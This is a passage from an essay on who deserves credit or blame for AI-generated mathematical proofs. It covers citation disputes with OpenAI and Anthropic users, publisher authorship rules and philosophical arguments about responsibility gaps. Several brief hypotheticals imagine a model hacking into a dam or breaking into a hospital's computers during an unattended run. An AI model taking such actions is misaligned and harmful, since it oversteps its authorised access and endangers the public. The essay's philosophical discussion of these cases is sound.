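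An answer's value also depends largely on the question. O'Donnell could have asked the model to prove many statements that nobody cares about. He asked about this one because Conitzer had recognized that it mattered and had kept raising it for a decade.

But someone who poses a problem may know very little about its answer. Conitzer didn't know whether to expect a fast method or a proof that none was likely. Erdős believed the opposite of what the OpenAI model proved about unit distances. It would be odd to say that he shared in disproving his own belief, although he deserves credit for a question that people worked on for 80 years. Patent law similarly doesn't treat stating a goal as conceiving the invention that achieves it.

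Some questions also take little originality. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* asks for a curve of rank at least 30, which would beat the existing record of 29. It's a useful challenge, but once the record stood at 29, almost anyone could have thought of asking for 30. If posers received a fixed share of the credit for every solution, people would have a reason to publish long lists of such questions, which AI systems could write for them. Juhász adds that the scarcity may not last. Some mathematicians now say that developing theories is what really matters and that AI isn't yet good at it, but he thinks that might soon change too.

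The old custom therefore seems right about who discovered the proof, but it gives too little credit for the question. People who pose problems would gain more from universities counting a fruitful problem as serious work in hiring and promotion than from authorship on papers they didn't write. Counting problems this way would also reward people like Conitzer, whose problems are too specialized to make anyone famous. Solvers can help by saying in a sentence where they got a question.

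### An argument from 2016

Earlier authors have a different kind of claim, because their work may be part of the answer. Stephen Miller's complaint about OpenAI's sphere-packing result concerns a step that he and Henry Cohn had already published.

The result is about how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in 2003 that any function meeting certain conditions gives an upper limit on the density, so mathematicians can lower the limit by finding better functions. OpenAI's model improved on a limit that had stood since 1978 in high dimensions. OpenAI also released a document explaining how the ideas came together. Miller (2026) says in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that the document presents applying a standard tool, the Mellin transform, to these functions as the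 first new idea in the work. The same step appears prominently in his 2016 paper with Cohn.

Miller accepts the main result and calls it a stunning accomplishment, but he objects that OpenAI didn't cite the 2016 paper, which was the first hit when he typed the obvious words into Google. He suggests that either OpenAI was careless or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer trace an idea to its source. He would like to believe the second explanation. He had trouble finding anyone at OpenAI to contact, and on August 16, two weeks after the announcement, he was still waiting for a reply.

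Accounts differ on whether the citation is missing. According to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, OpenAI's paper does cite Cohn and Miller once, for a preliminary step. Both accounts could be accurate, because Miller's examples come from the explanatory document and OpenAI had promised to update the paper. If the paper cites them only for a preliminary step, readers still would not learn who first had the idea that Miller is concerned about.

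A second result in the same batch, which shows that some groups (a kind of algebraic structure) cannot be approximated in a certain way by simpler ones, led to a similar complaint. Scientific American reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later one, called the combination "creative and at the same time elementary." Francesco Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper. He blamed the company for saying in its publicity that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. OpenAI later changed that wording.

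The model still deserves credit for the main discovery despite both complaints. Combining two known ideas to settle a famous question is a discovery, and mathematicians have always worked this way. But the complaints do affect how much of each proof counts as new, which matters especially when the company describing the achievement also sells the model.

Miller's accusation of "plagiarizing" needs more evidence than his complaint about the citation. He can show that OpenAI owed him a citation just by pointing to the earlier paper, but to show plagiarism he would have to show that the idea came from that paper, or at least that OpenAI had been reckless about where it came from. He infers from the similar passages that the paper was in the training data, which is likely for a decade-old paper that is free online. Even so, the model could have applied a standard tool to a well-known family of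 functions without relying on that paper.

### Curves from a familiar surface?

In the elliptic-curve dispute, the solvers published their answer without explaining how they found it. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Some of its points have coordinates that are whole numbers or fractions, and a rule combines two such points to give another. The curve's *rank* is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite set. Curves of high rank are very hard to find.

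Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains that both curves came from the same K3 surface, a geometric object that contains a family of elliptic curves. A typical curve in the family has 17 independent points. Elkies and Klagsbrun filtered the family for promising curves and searched each one for more points. They found 12 more on the record curve.

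Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell found two curves with Claude, one of rank at least 30 and one of rank at least 31. The first appeared on a public leaderboard on August 20, 2026, and the second three days later. Here too, sources give credit differently. Epoch AI reports that the leaderboard credits Claude, "with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell." *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) credits the two people "with the help of Claude." The mathematician Andrej Dujella's record table, *Rank ≥ 31*, lists only Alpöge and Howell.

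None of these credit lines mentions Elkies or Klagsbrun. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, who found it unfortunate that someone else had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude" to reveal that they used earlier human work, including that of Elkies and Klagsbrun.

It isn't clear how much the new curves owe to that work. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) gives explicit formulas for the surface and reports that the curves of rank 30 and 31 do not belong to the same family. It also says that, as far as its authors know, every curve of rank above 24 known before the summer of 2026 came from that surface. One surface can contain several families, so Claude may have used a different family from the same surface, or it may have borrowed the search method and applied it elsewhere. Alpöge and Howell had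 not revealed their method when the paper appeared in August.

They didn't need to reveal it to claim the record, because a solution is an equation and a list of points that anyone can check by computer. A paper would have needed a list of references, and referees might have asked for missing ones. A leaderboard entry makes it easy to get credit for a result without crediting the people whose ideas made it possible. Elkies and Klagsbrun deserve a clear acknowledgment if Claude relied on their work, but the new record would still belong to whoever found the curve.

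Elkies and Klagsbrun soon earned some credit of their own. By October 17 they and Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32, which theHigherGeometer (2026) described as the only known example.

### A rumor about Navier-Stokes

Miller, Elkies and Klagsbrun had all published their work, but Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had not published theirs when OpenAI began working on the Navier-Stokes problem. This makes their dispute with the company harder to settle.

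The official problem has four versions. Two require a proof that a smoothly flowing fluid stays smooth, and the other two require an example of a flow that breaks down. The examples may include a smooth outside force pushing the fluid. Buckmaster and Alpöge were working toward such an example and had already found one for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Their work extended a program by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced breakdowns using rougher forces. Buckmaster credits those two with the basic idea.

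Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result 12 hours after Buckmaster announced his work with Alpöge. OpenAI's example also uses a smooth outside force, which Buckmaster says worried him because he knew of almost nobody else trying that route. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. He says he asked the company whether it had trained its model on those sessions and didn't get an answer. But he says he isn't accusing anyone and doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data.

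According to OpenAI's account, it heard rumors on September 1 that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it decided to try its newest model on all the ones still open. It gave different versions of the Navier-Stokes problem to separate groups of AI agents. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

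OpenAI acknowledges hearing a rumor that it later realized was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the two men's work before its release, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data from the two men's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. OpenAI also recognizes their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force and says that the proofs differ significantly.

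OpenAI's account weakens the suspicion about the route, because the version with an outside force was already on the official list, and a company that tried every version would have tried that one without a tip. But the account can't settle the question about training, which outsiders have no way to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the wider problem as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

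Even the rumor may have helped. Conitzer found his proof more easily once he knew which answer to expect, and OpenAI had a reason to spend heavily on these problems once it heard that someone had solved two of them. But news that a problem has been solved doesn't contain an argument, so it might earn Buckmaster and Alpöge a mention in the history of the proof, but not a share of the credit for discovering it.

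Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a stronger claim. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one the two had suggested with Fan Zheng. OpenAI's paper cites their work, so the remaining question is whether a citation is enough recognition for a strategy that may have shaped the whole proof. A reader of the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog made a similar point about Buckmaster, arguing that he should have tried to collaborate with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead of "outgunning them by using LLMs." Buckmaster had met the usual standard by building on published work and crediting it generously, but the reader was asking for something more generous.

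In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) wants mathematicians to demand a record of how AI systems reach their results, including the agents, prompts, dates and training data. An advisory group formed to help OpenAI has also called for such details. One reader objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible. Woit answered that reproducibility wasn't the point, and that mathematicians need to understand how the new tools are being used. Dated prompts would also help with priority disputes. They could show, for example, whether OpenAI's staff had steered the agents toward an idea from Buckmaster's drafts, though not what the model had learned in training.

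The reader who criticized Buckmaster complained that Alpöge hadn't released prompts or transcripts either, for the elliptic curves or the Jacobian counterexample. A disclosure rule would have to apply to Alpöge and Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

### Citing, confiding and training

A missing citation, a leaked idea and a paper in the training data call for different remedies, and an AI company can be guilty of one without the others. People in these disputes sometimes treat all three as the same offense.

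*Citation* is for work that other people can already read. It tells readers who had an idea first, even if the person who found it later never saw the earlier paper. A missing citation is usually easy to fix. Ananth, for example, remembered the earlier unclonable-encryption construction in time to credit it. An AI company that has just spent heavily on a proof can afford to have specialists search the literature before announcing it.

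An *unpublished idea* needs more protection, because its owner can't point to a public record. If somebody shares one in confidence and another person uses it without permission, the owner can lose the discovery itself. A citation would be a poor remedy, and the fair choices are usually to wait, to ask, or to offer to write the paper together. Juhász wants people to distinguish this kind of misuse from competition. Some mathematicians objected to OpenAI entering the race at all after it heard the rumor, but he points out that mathematicians have often scooped one another, and says he always thinks twice before discussing his own projects. Peter Shor, a mathematician at MIT, gave an example in a comment on Woit's post. Someone mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university, who soon posted a similar result, and the first person could do little about it.

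Credit for work in the training data is harder to judge. During training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly in response to an enormous amount of text. One paper may have no noticeable effect on a later proof, or the model may reproduce its central argument almost exactly. Juhász compares this to a mathematician who hears an idea, forgets the conversation, and later "independently" rediscovers it. He says he isn't claiming this happened with Navier-Stokes.

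The comparison is useful because it distinguishes being guilty from owing credit. A mathematician who honestly forgot a conversation hasn't stolen anything, but should still acknowledge the source if a colleague later produces the email in which the idea first appeared. An AI company is in a similar position when someone recognizes an old argument in its model's proof, so OpenAI can owe Miller a citation even if nobody there had heard of his paper.

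Fortnow says in *Authorship in the AI Age* that earlier authors should get citations and not authorship, which seems right for most people whose work is in the training data. A mathematician whose paper merely helped a model learn algebra has about as much claim to its theorems as a textbook author has to a former student's. But citing the right people requires knowing which work the model relied on. People writing papers can usually remember some of their sources, but a model may not be able to identify its own, so its user or developer has to look for them afterwards.

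If a model learned something from an unpublished draft in a chat, a literature search would not find the draft, and its author might never learn what had happened. AI companies therefore have good reason not to train on researchers' unpublished work without clear permission. This policy would also protect the companies, since they could then deny outright any claim that a model had learned from such work without permission.

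### Who ordered the trip?

Nobody seems to have asked who in a fatal crash corresponds to the person who posed the problem. The obvious candidate is whoever ordered the trip. Suppose a hotel clerk orders a driverless taxi for a guest, and the taxi kills a pedestrian. The clerk is causally responsible for the death but has committed no crime, unless ordering the trip was reckless or criminally negligent. In Tempe, Uber had ordered the trip, but any case against it would have rested on how it designed and supervised its tests.

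The clerk who orders a trip, though, is more like the person who prompts the AI than the person who poses the problem. O'Donnell started the run, while Conitzer had only identified a problem worth working on. Erdős died in 1996, 30 years before OpenAI's model answered his question about unit distances, so he could not have prompted it.

A better match is someone who sets a challenge. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle could finish a course through the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle finished. The agency doubled the prize for a second race in 2005, and a team from Stanford won. People credit Stanford with winning the race and DARPA with thinking of it. Mathematicians divide credit between solvers and posers in much the same way. If a vehicle had killed a spectator, DARPA might have had to answer for planning the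 course badly, but not simply for setting the challenge.

The comparison fails on time and intention. Blame usually weakens as more people make their own choices between the first step and the harm, and a prosecutor has little interest in who first suggested building a road. But someone who poses a problem can still be honored for it after centuries of other people's choices, as Fermat was. People who pose problems also want an answer, even if they hope for a different one, whereas the hotel clerk never wanted anyone to get hurt.

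The earlier authors also have a rough counterpart in the customers whose cars supply some of the video used to train Tesla's driving software. If a car running that software later kills someone, no prosecutor would charge a customer whose ordinary trip to work was in the training data. That customer had no control over what Tesla built and no reason to foresee the crash. By the same reasoning, a mathematician doesn't share the credit for a theorem just by having a paper in the training data. But Miller bases his claim on a particular step in the proof, and he can point to the page where he and Cohn published it. A Tesla customer could almost never trace a crash to a moment of their own bad driving in this way.

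## Can the AI system itself be credited or blamed?

So far, only people and companies have claimed credit, although an AI model produced most of the mathematics in many of these cases. Models have received some credit from the people involved, as when Aaronson congratulated Claude and OpenAI attributed ten results to its own system. But academic publishers don't let a model be an author, and no prosecutor has charged a car over a fatal crash.

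### What publishers require of an author

Many publishers take their rule on AI from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises academic journals. Under COPE (2023), an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It also isn't a legal entity, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and license agreements. People who use AI tools in their research must disclose this and are fully responsible for whatever the tools contribute. The American Mathematical Society's publications committee has adopted COPE's statement (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*), so the rule covers mathematics too.

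The Association for Computing Machinery similarly requires authors to take full responsibility for everything in a paper and does not let them list tools such as ChatGPT as co-authors (ACM, 2023). Since a 2026 change, authors no longer have to disclose that AI helped with the writing, but they must describe in detail how they used it in the research itself, according to SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the guidelines of an ACM conference on computing education. Every named author is accountable for any error in the paper, whether it came from a person or a model.

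Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and thousands of other journals, has taken a firmer position on AI authorship. In an earlier policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the company wrote that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria," which left room to change the policy later. In the August 2026 version, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), it says that accountability and responsibility "always remain human." The company now prohibits naming an AI system as an author or presenting AI-generated analysis or conclusions as a human's work. A mathematician with a machine-made proof therefore can't list the model as an author or hide what it did.

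Medical journals haven't opened authorship to AI either. In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations, which tells researchers not to list an AI system as an author or cite it as one.

### A clause that Gowers would not sign

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) applies a similar rule to credit as well as authorship. A working group of 16 people wrote it after a September 2025 conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship," the group writes that credit and responsibility still belong to humans in the mathematical community and "should not be given to automated systems." It adds that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human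 labor behind a result."

Mathematicians can easily obey the part about automated systems by leaving the model's name off the paper, but deciding which humans deserve the credit is harder. Elsewhere in the declaration, the working group says that results are attributable to "specific authors" who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. But the clause appeals to collective labor, which includes the work of people who didn't make the discovery, such as the generations of number theorists who made the unit distance result possible.

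Gowers attended the Leiden conference and is glad the declaration exists, but he has not signed it because it contains confident assertions about matters he is unsure of. He most doubts the clause on authorship, one of its eleven recommendations to individual mathematicians. He imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds there and produces formally checked proofs. In that case, he writes, "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for." He supposes that language models could also explain the proofs well, and asks why anyone should resist such a future.

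Gowers would be sad if mathematicians lost the pleasure of solving problems themselves, but he finds that a weak reason for everyone else to wait longer for results. He suggests that people might get used to theorems that belong to nobody, just as they accept that most stars have no name. He worries more that people will stop making the effort to become experts, until nobody understands the mathematics that machines have produced. He notes that nobody has credited the solution of the unit distance problem to a human, and he thinks nobody should.

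Gowers is probably right about credit in his example, but a human would still have something to take responsibility for. Proof-checking software does not look for missing citations, as Stephen Miller's complaint against OpenAI showed, and the declaration makes human authors responsible for citations as well as correctness. Gowers expects this to matter less as mathematicians care less about who owns a result and models get better at revealing their sources.

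### Harris's defense

In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Michael Harris, who belonged to the working group, defends the clause. He argues that logic could not settle the matter, that authorship is a social convention, and that people who sign the declaration are expressing their values. He calls this a political choice, in Aristotle's sense of a choice about the common good. He reports that Tom Hales, who proved a centuries-old conjecture about stacking spheres, also refuses to sign, for the same reason as Gowers.

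Harris takes both men to believe that an AI system is the legitimate author of the unit distance result. Gowers's post supports only the weaker claim that no human is the legitimate author, and he may want the author line left empty.

Harris has good evidence from the history of physics that authorship is a convention. Drawing on work by the historian Peter Galison, he describes a collaboration at Stanford that decided in 1988 to name all its physicists as authors on its physics papers, but its engineers only on the first one. A 1994 policy at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, required authors to work twelve hours a week on the experiment, a threshold that can't be derived from the meaning of the word "author."

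A reader of Silicon Reckoner objected that people can't settle every such question by choice. Nobody applied the word "fall" to robots before robots existed, but whether a robot can fall is not a political matter. The objection has some merit. The physicists at Stanford could choose whose names to print, but their choice couldn't change the fact that the engineers had built the detector. Likewise, mathematicians can decide that only humans may sign papers without changing who or what found a proof.

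Harris's own view is that an author must intend to be one. If a huge pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the pile would not be the author. That's plainly right, but luck may explain it just as well as the lack of intention does. If someone stacked the blocks again and they fell, they would almost certainly spell nonsense, whereas a model that has proved one hard theorem can often prove another. The example doesn't show whether something that finds proofs reliably, but without intending to, can be an author.

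### The argument from accountability

The publishers' reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. Answering for the work means defending it, correcting or withdrawing it if it is wrong, and accepting the consequences.
3. An AI system cannot do these things.
4. Therefore, an AI system cannot be an author.

The Leiden working group goes further by keeping credit from AI systems along with responsibility.

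Many human authors can't answer for a whole paper either, and the philosopher Neil Levy thinks this undermines the rule that authors must be able to (*Responsibility is not required for authorship*, 2024). Someone who analyzes the data for a large medical trial may barely understand the hypothesis, and in some collaborations nobody understands every part. Levy concludes in *AI Authorship*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, that it seems arbitrary to hold machines to a standard that journals don't apply to people.

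Levy is more cautious in the journal article, where he offers three options. Journals could drop the requirement, but they might then have to accept that some AI systems already qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly, which would disqualify many scientists and leave some papers with no author. Or they could ask authors to answer only for their own contributions, a test Levy thinks AI systems would still fail. Ethics Blog, from Uppsala University, favors a similar rule, with an added duty to speak up about suspected irregularities elsewhere in the study. The publishers' argument therefore still holds if "the work" in its first step means an author's own part of it.

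Dead authors are a more awkward case because they can't answer for anything, yet ACM allows them to be co-authors if their estate or next of kin agrees. This exception makes sense if every paper needs someone to answer for it but not every author has to do so.

Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, defends a rule of that kind in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026). He argues that journals need a *guarantor*, an identifiable human who vouches for the claims and sources and who can be punished if they turn out to be false. In his view, accountability comes from submitting the paper rather than composing it. One of the chairs of a 2027 ACM conference similarly takes full responsibility for *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post that he says an AI mostly wrote.

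Schuklenk would leave funders and hiring committees to decide who deserves credit. But if one guarantor is enough, journals can no longer cite accountability as a reason to keep a model's name off the rest of the author list. They would need another reason, such as Harris's.

The philosopher Ryan Miller, in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*, disputes the claim that AI systems can't be responsible. He argues that any language model that can contribute to science can also be wrong, because contributing requires really using language. Using language means following rules, and anything that follows rules can also break them, as a model does when it makes up a fact.

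He then argues that being responsible for an error can only mean being able to learn from mistakes. Models meet that standard, because developers can retrain them on their errors. Responsibility can't mean facing legal penalties, because dead authors don't face any. If it means losing reputation, models already do so when they get things wrong.

This standard is too low. If a published proof turns out to contain an invented lemma, somebody has to find out which results depend on it, warn the people who used them and withdraw the paper. Retraining the model may prevent the next invented lemma, but it doesn't correct the published one. Moreover, the developer does the retraining and decides whether and when to do it.

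Ryan Miller is more persuasive about how much of an author's job a model can already do. He quotes medical editors' guidelines from 1986, which required authors to be able to defend a paper's content and be willing to publicly admit errors and explain them. A model can do much of this when asked. But a reader who finds a mistake two years later can't rely on the same model still being available, remembering the paper or having any power to retract it. These limits come from how companies run their models today, and a company could change them. The argument from accountability therefore supports Springer Nature's earlier word "currently" better than its new word "always."

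### From answering to discovering

Robert Pennock, a philosopher at Michigan State University, defends the publishers' conclusion in American Scientist (2024). He argues that AI can be responsible for an error only as faulty brakes are responsible for a crash, by causing it, whereas a mechanic can also be to blame. Credit requires the same kind of responsibility as blame, he argues, so AI doesn't earn credit either.

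Pennock compares an author's name on a paper to a signature endorsing a check. Authors promise that they have done the necessary tests and will stand by the results, but they don't claim to have created every sentence. This is a good account of what Turturean's name means on the Aaronson-Ambainis paper. But an endorsement doesn't show who earned the money. If authorship is an endorsement, excluding AI systems from it leaves open who made the discovery.

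The same account helps with the objection that it is false to name a human as the author of a machine's proof. OpenAI gave this reason for attributing its ten results to its own system. A reader of Silicon Reckoner similarly saw no reason to require human authors for those results or the Jacobian counterexample, and didn't understand what such a requirement would mean.

Hiring committees and newspapers usually take a name on a paper to mean that the person found the result. If everyone read it as Pennock does, a human name on a machine's proof would be accurate, provided that the person had checked the proof. A plain statement of what the model did would correct the usual reading, and Springer Nature's rules now require authors to disclose the model's work. Pennock would replace the author line with something like film credits, which list people by role and can also mention the cameras.

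Disclosing the use of AI doesn't help when no human qualifies as an author. ACM requires every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. Someone who pastes a famous conjecture into a model and gets back a complete proof arguably hasn't made one, and the model can't be listed as an author, so a correct and important paper could have no eligible author. Schuklenk calls "authorless" papers a pseudo-problem because any competent person can check a paper and guarantee it. That would get the proof published, but only in a journal that accepts a guarantor who hasn't made the contribution ACM requires of authors.

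### Why nobody prosecutes a car

When a reader argued that an AI system could be an author, Harris replied that he looked forward to prosecutors arguing that a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, after hacking into a dam, "deserves a long jail sentence or the electric chair." A reader answered that some future version might get either sentence if a court established that it was sentient and responsible. Jail would mean confining the model to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems, and execution would mean erasing it.

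Harris had made the same point more seriously with the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide tank in India and killed thousands of people. People argued in court for decades about who was responsible, but nobody blamed the tank itself. In 2010 an Indian court convicted former managers of the company's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

Unlike a tank, a self-driving car does select one maneuver over another. It still makes a poor defendant, because some purposes of punishment don't need a trial and the others don't work on a car. Governments can already take a dangerous car off the road, as Arizona did with Uber's test fleet about a week after the Tempe crash, and engineers can correct its software. A trial would add condemnation and perhaps a warning to others, but the Volvo in Tempe could not have understood condemnation or feared a warning.

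English law once penalized objects and animals. Until 1846, a cart or horse that killed someone was forfeit to the Crown. The owner usually paid its value instead, so any deterrent effect would have been on the owner.

A language model is a harder case than a car because it can state a law, predict the penalty and take both into account in a plan, so it might respond to the threat of punishment much as people do. But whether it could *deserve* punishment probably depends on whether it has experiences or cares about what happens to it. Nobody knows how to establish that, and the reader who answered Harris assumed that a court had done so.

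### What legal personhood would add

Companies don't have experiences either, but they can be defendants because the law treats them as persons. They can own property, sign contracts and pay fines. Ryan Miller notes that legal scholars have proposed forms of personhood that would let algorithms enter into contracts too.

Legal personhood would remove one of COPE's two reasons for excluding AI systems as authors, because a model that had it could sign a license agreement. It might not be enough for publishers, since ACM wouldn't accept OpenAI as an author even though OpenAI is already a legal person.

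Personhood would help even less with criminal guilt. If the legal person consisted only of software, a court would have no manager's or employee's state of mind to examine. Legislators would have to either treat some feature of the software as a guilty mind or create offenses that don't require one.

Fining the software would also be a problem, because somebody else would have to supply the money. A carmaker could make each car's software a separate legal person with a small bank account, so that victims could collect only what was in it. The software would then absorb the blame for the company. This might be worse than humans absorbing the blame for machines, which is what worries Elish, because the software would lose nothing it cared about.

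It is also unclear what would count as one defendant. Turturean and OpenAI both ran many instances of a model at the same time. If one instance broke into a dam, erasing it would leave identical ones running, while erasing the model would also shut down the instances that had done nothing wrong. People who give credit usually write "Claude" without asking which instance had the idea.

### A discoverer who could not stand trial

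Harris's remark holds only if anything that can be credited with a discovery can also be charged with a crime, and that isn't true even of people. In 2021 a four-year-old, Lily Wilder, spotted a dinosaur footprint on a Welsh beach. Nobody under ten can be guilty of a crime in Wales, but she is still credited with finding the footprint, and she didn't need to be able to answer for the find to a court or a journal to get that credit.

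She did need to notice the footprint, because a camera pointed at the same rock would have recorded it without discovering anything. Pennock uses a similar test when he points out that a computer can process a radio telescope's data, but it took Jocelyn Bell to recognize the first pulsar's signal as more than a glitch. In 2024 he thought machines still needed a person for this.

The Aaronson-Ambainis run is hard to describe that way. Instances of the model chose which ideas to pursue and tested them without human guidance. If credit requires recognizing what one has found, the model came much closer to meeting that requirement than a telescope does, whether or not it was aware of anything.

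Turturean's timeline is the evidence that the model found the proof, which is a claim about how the proof came about. Saying that the model deserves praise would be a claim about its mind, and there is no comparable evidence for that. A paper can report in its text that the model found the proof and name a human guarantor without implying that the model could be put on trial.

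## Should credit follow the same rule as blame?

The reader of Silicon Reckoner who wanted whoever takes the credit for a publication to take the blame too assumed that credit and blame go together. Cohen Ganot and Pennock make similar assumptions. Several philosophers disagree, arguing that someone who uses AI can be fully to blame for its bad output yet deserve hardly any praise for its good output. If they are right, we can't turn a rule about fatal crashes into a rule about proofs just by replacing blame with praise.

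### Two gaps

A *responsibility gap* is a harm caused by a machine for which no human seems fairly to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues for it in roughly four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines go on learning while they operate, so they act on rules that nobody wrote and nobody can fully predict.
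3. Neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over what such a machine does.
4. Therefore, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for it.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible overall, but a machine can't learn by trial and error without making errors. Matthias thinks society is unwilling to give up such machines, so it will have to change its moral practice and its laws.

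The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a harsher conclusion in 2007, that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. But if one of these weapons commits a war crime, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The programmers may have warned that its choices were unpredictable, the commanding officer didn't make the choice, and nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer.

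Both arguments excuse people too easily by treating anyone who can't predict a machine's particular action as lacking control over it. Someone who lets a bull loose in a shopping street can't predict whom it will hurt, but is still to blame for letting it loose. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings. A gap remains only if everyone who built the machine or put it to use took reasonable care. That was not so in Tempe, where Uber had deliberately chosen the rule that delayed braking and Vasquez could have looked up from her phone.

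An *achievement gap* is a good result produced by a machine for which no human seems fairly to deserve praise. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm introduced the idea in an argument about automation at work:

1. The size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person's own actions produced it rather than luck, what it cost the person in effort or time, and whether the person acted voluntarily.
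2. Machines usually take over many of the actions that produce the result, and they lower the cost to the people who still take part.
3. The tasks left for people are often less valuable, such as maintaining a machine or following its instructions.
4. Therefore, automated work can produce valuable results that are only small achievements for the people involved, or none at all.

Danaher and Nyholm's main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers built it and supervised its use, but they didn't work out its winning moves. OpenAI's staff were in the same position when their model chose the number systems for the unit distance proof.

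In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that automation may create achievement gaps, from a stronger one. The weak version is enough to raise a question about credit for a single proof.

The premise about cost is the weakest, because Danaher and Nyholm accept that finding an easier way to produce a result can itself be an achievement. Turturean's harness may be an example, depending on how much it contributed to the proof.

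Lack of control can't explain why people would deserve more blame than praise. Matthias counts gratitude and praise, as well as resentment and censure, among the ways of holding people responsible, so his argument from lack of control would rule out both praise and blame.

### Full blame, little praise

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that people can deserve blame for a bad outcome they didn't intend if they were reckless or negligent, but to deserve credit for a good outcome, they must put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. A language model lets someone produce a finished text with almost none of these. The user has therefore done little to deserve praise if the text is excellent, but is still to blame if it misleads people because they didn't check it. Having put little work into the text is no excuse.

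Suppose someone pastes a conjecture into a model and posts the resulting proof without reading it. If the proof is wrong and other mathematicians waste a month on it, they can reasonably be angry with the person who posted it, but they have no matching reason to admire that person if the proof is right. In the University of Oxford's *Tackling the ethical dilemma of responsibility in Large Language Models*, Nyholm and Danaher, two of the co-authors, said that people will likely do useful work but get less satisfaction and recognition at work than they used to.

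This argument is strongest when the user did very little, but some people who use AI do much more. Ragavan, for example, regularly checked and redirected his model. A mathematician who sees at a glance why the model's approach is failing also shows talent, even if typing the correction takes ten seconds. Porsdam Mann later co-wrote the defense of Professor Jones, the imagined academic who earns authorship by supplying a thesis, criticizing the model's drafts and checking the result. The two positions are consistent, because Jones uses skills that the person who pastes in a conjecture does not.

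The claim about blame also has limits. A careless user can be fully to blame, but the developer may be to blame too. The claim also doesn't apply to careful users. Suppose a prompter has a proof checked in Lean, asks two specialists to read the formal statement and searches the literature, but they all miss an obscure mistake in the statement. Nobody was negligent, so Porsdam Mann and colleagues give no reason to blame the prompter, and the mistake leaves a real but fairly harmless responsibility gap.

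Their practical advice is to submit the prompts and the model's output as an appendix to the paper, as they did after using ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document. The appendix helps readers judge how much skill and effort the authors contributed, which is what credit depends on under the asymmetry.

### Credit for not paying attention

Vasquez was guilty because she failed to watch the road, but nobody earns credit by failing to do something. If a prompter starts a run, forgets about it over a weekend and comes back to a finished proof, the forgetting adds nothing to the prompter's claim to credit. If the model had spent the weekend breaking into a hospital's computers, the forgetting would be the main reason to blame the prompter.

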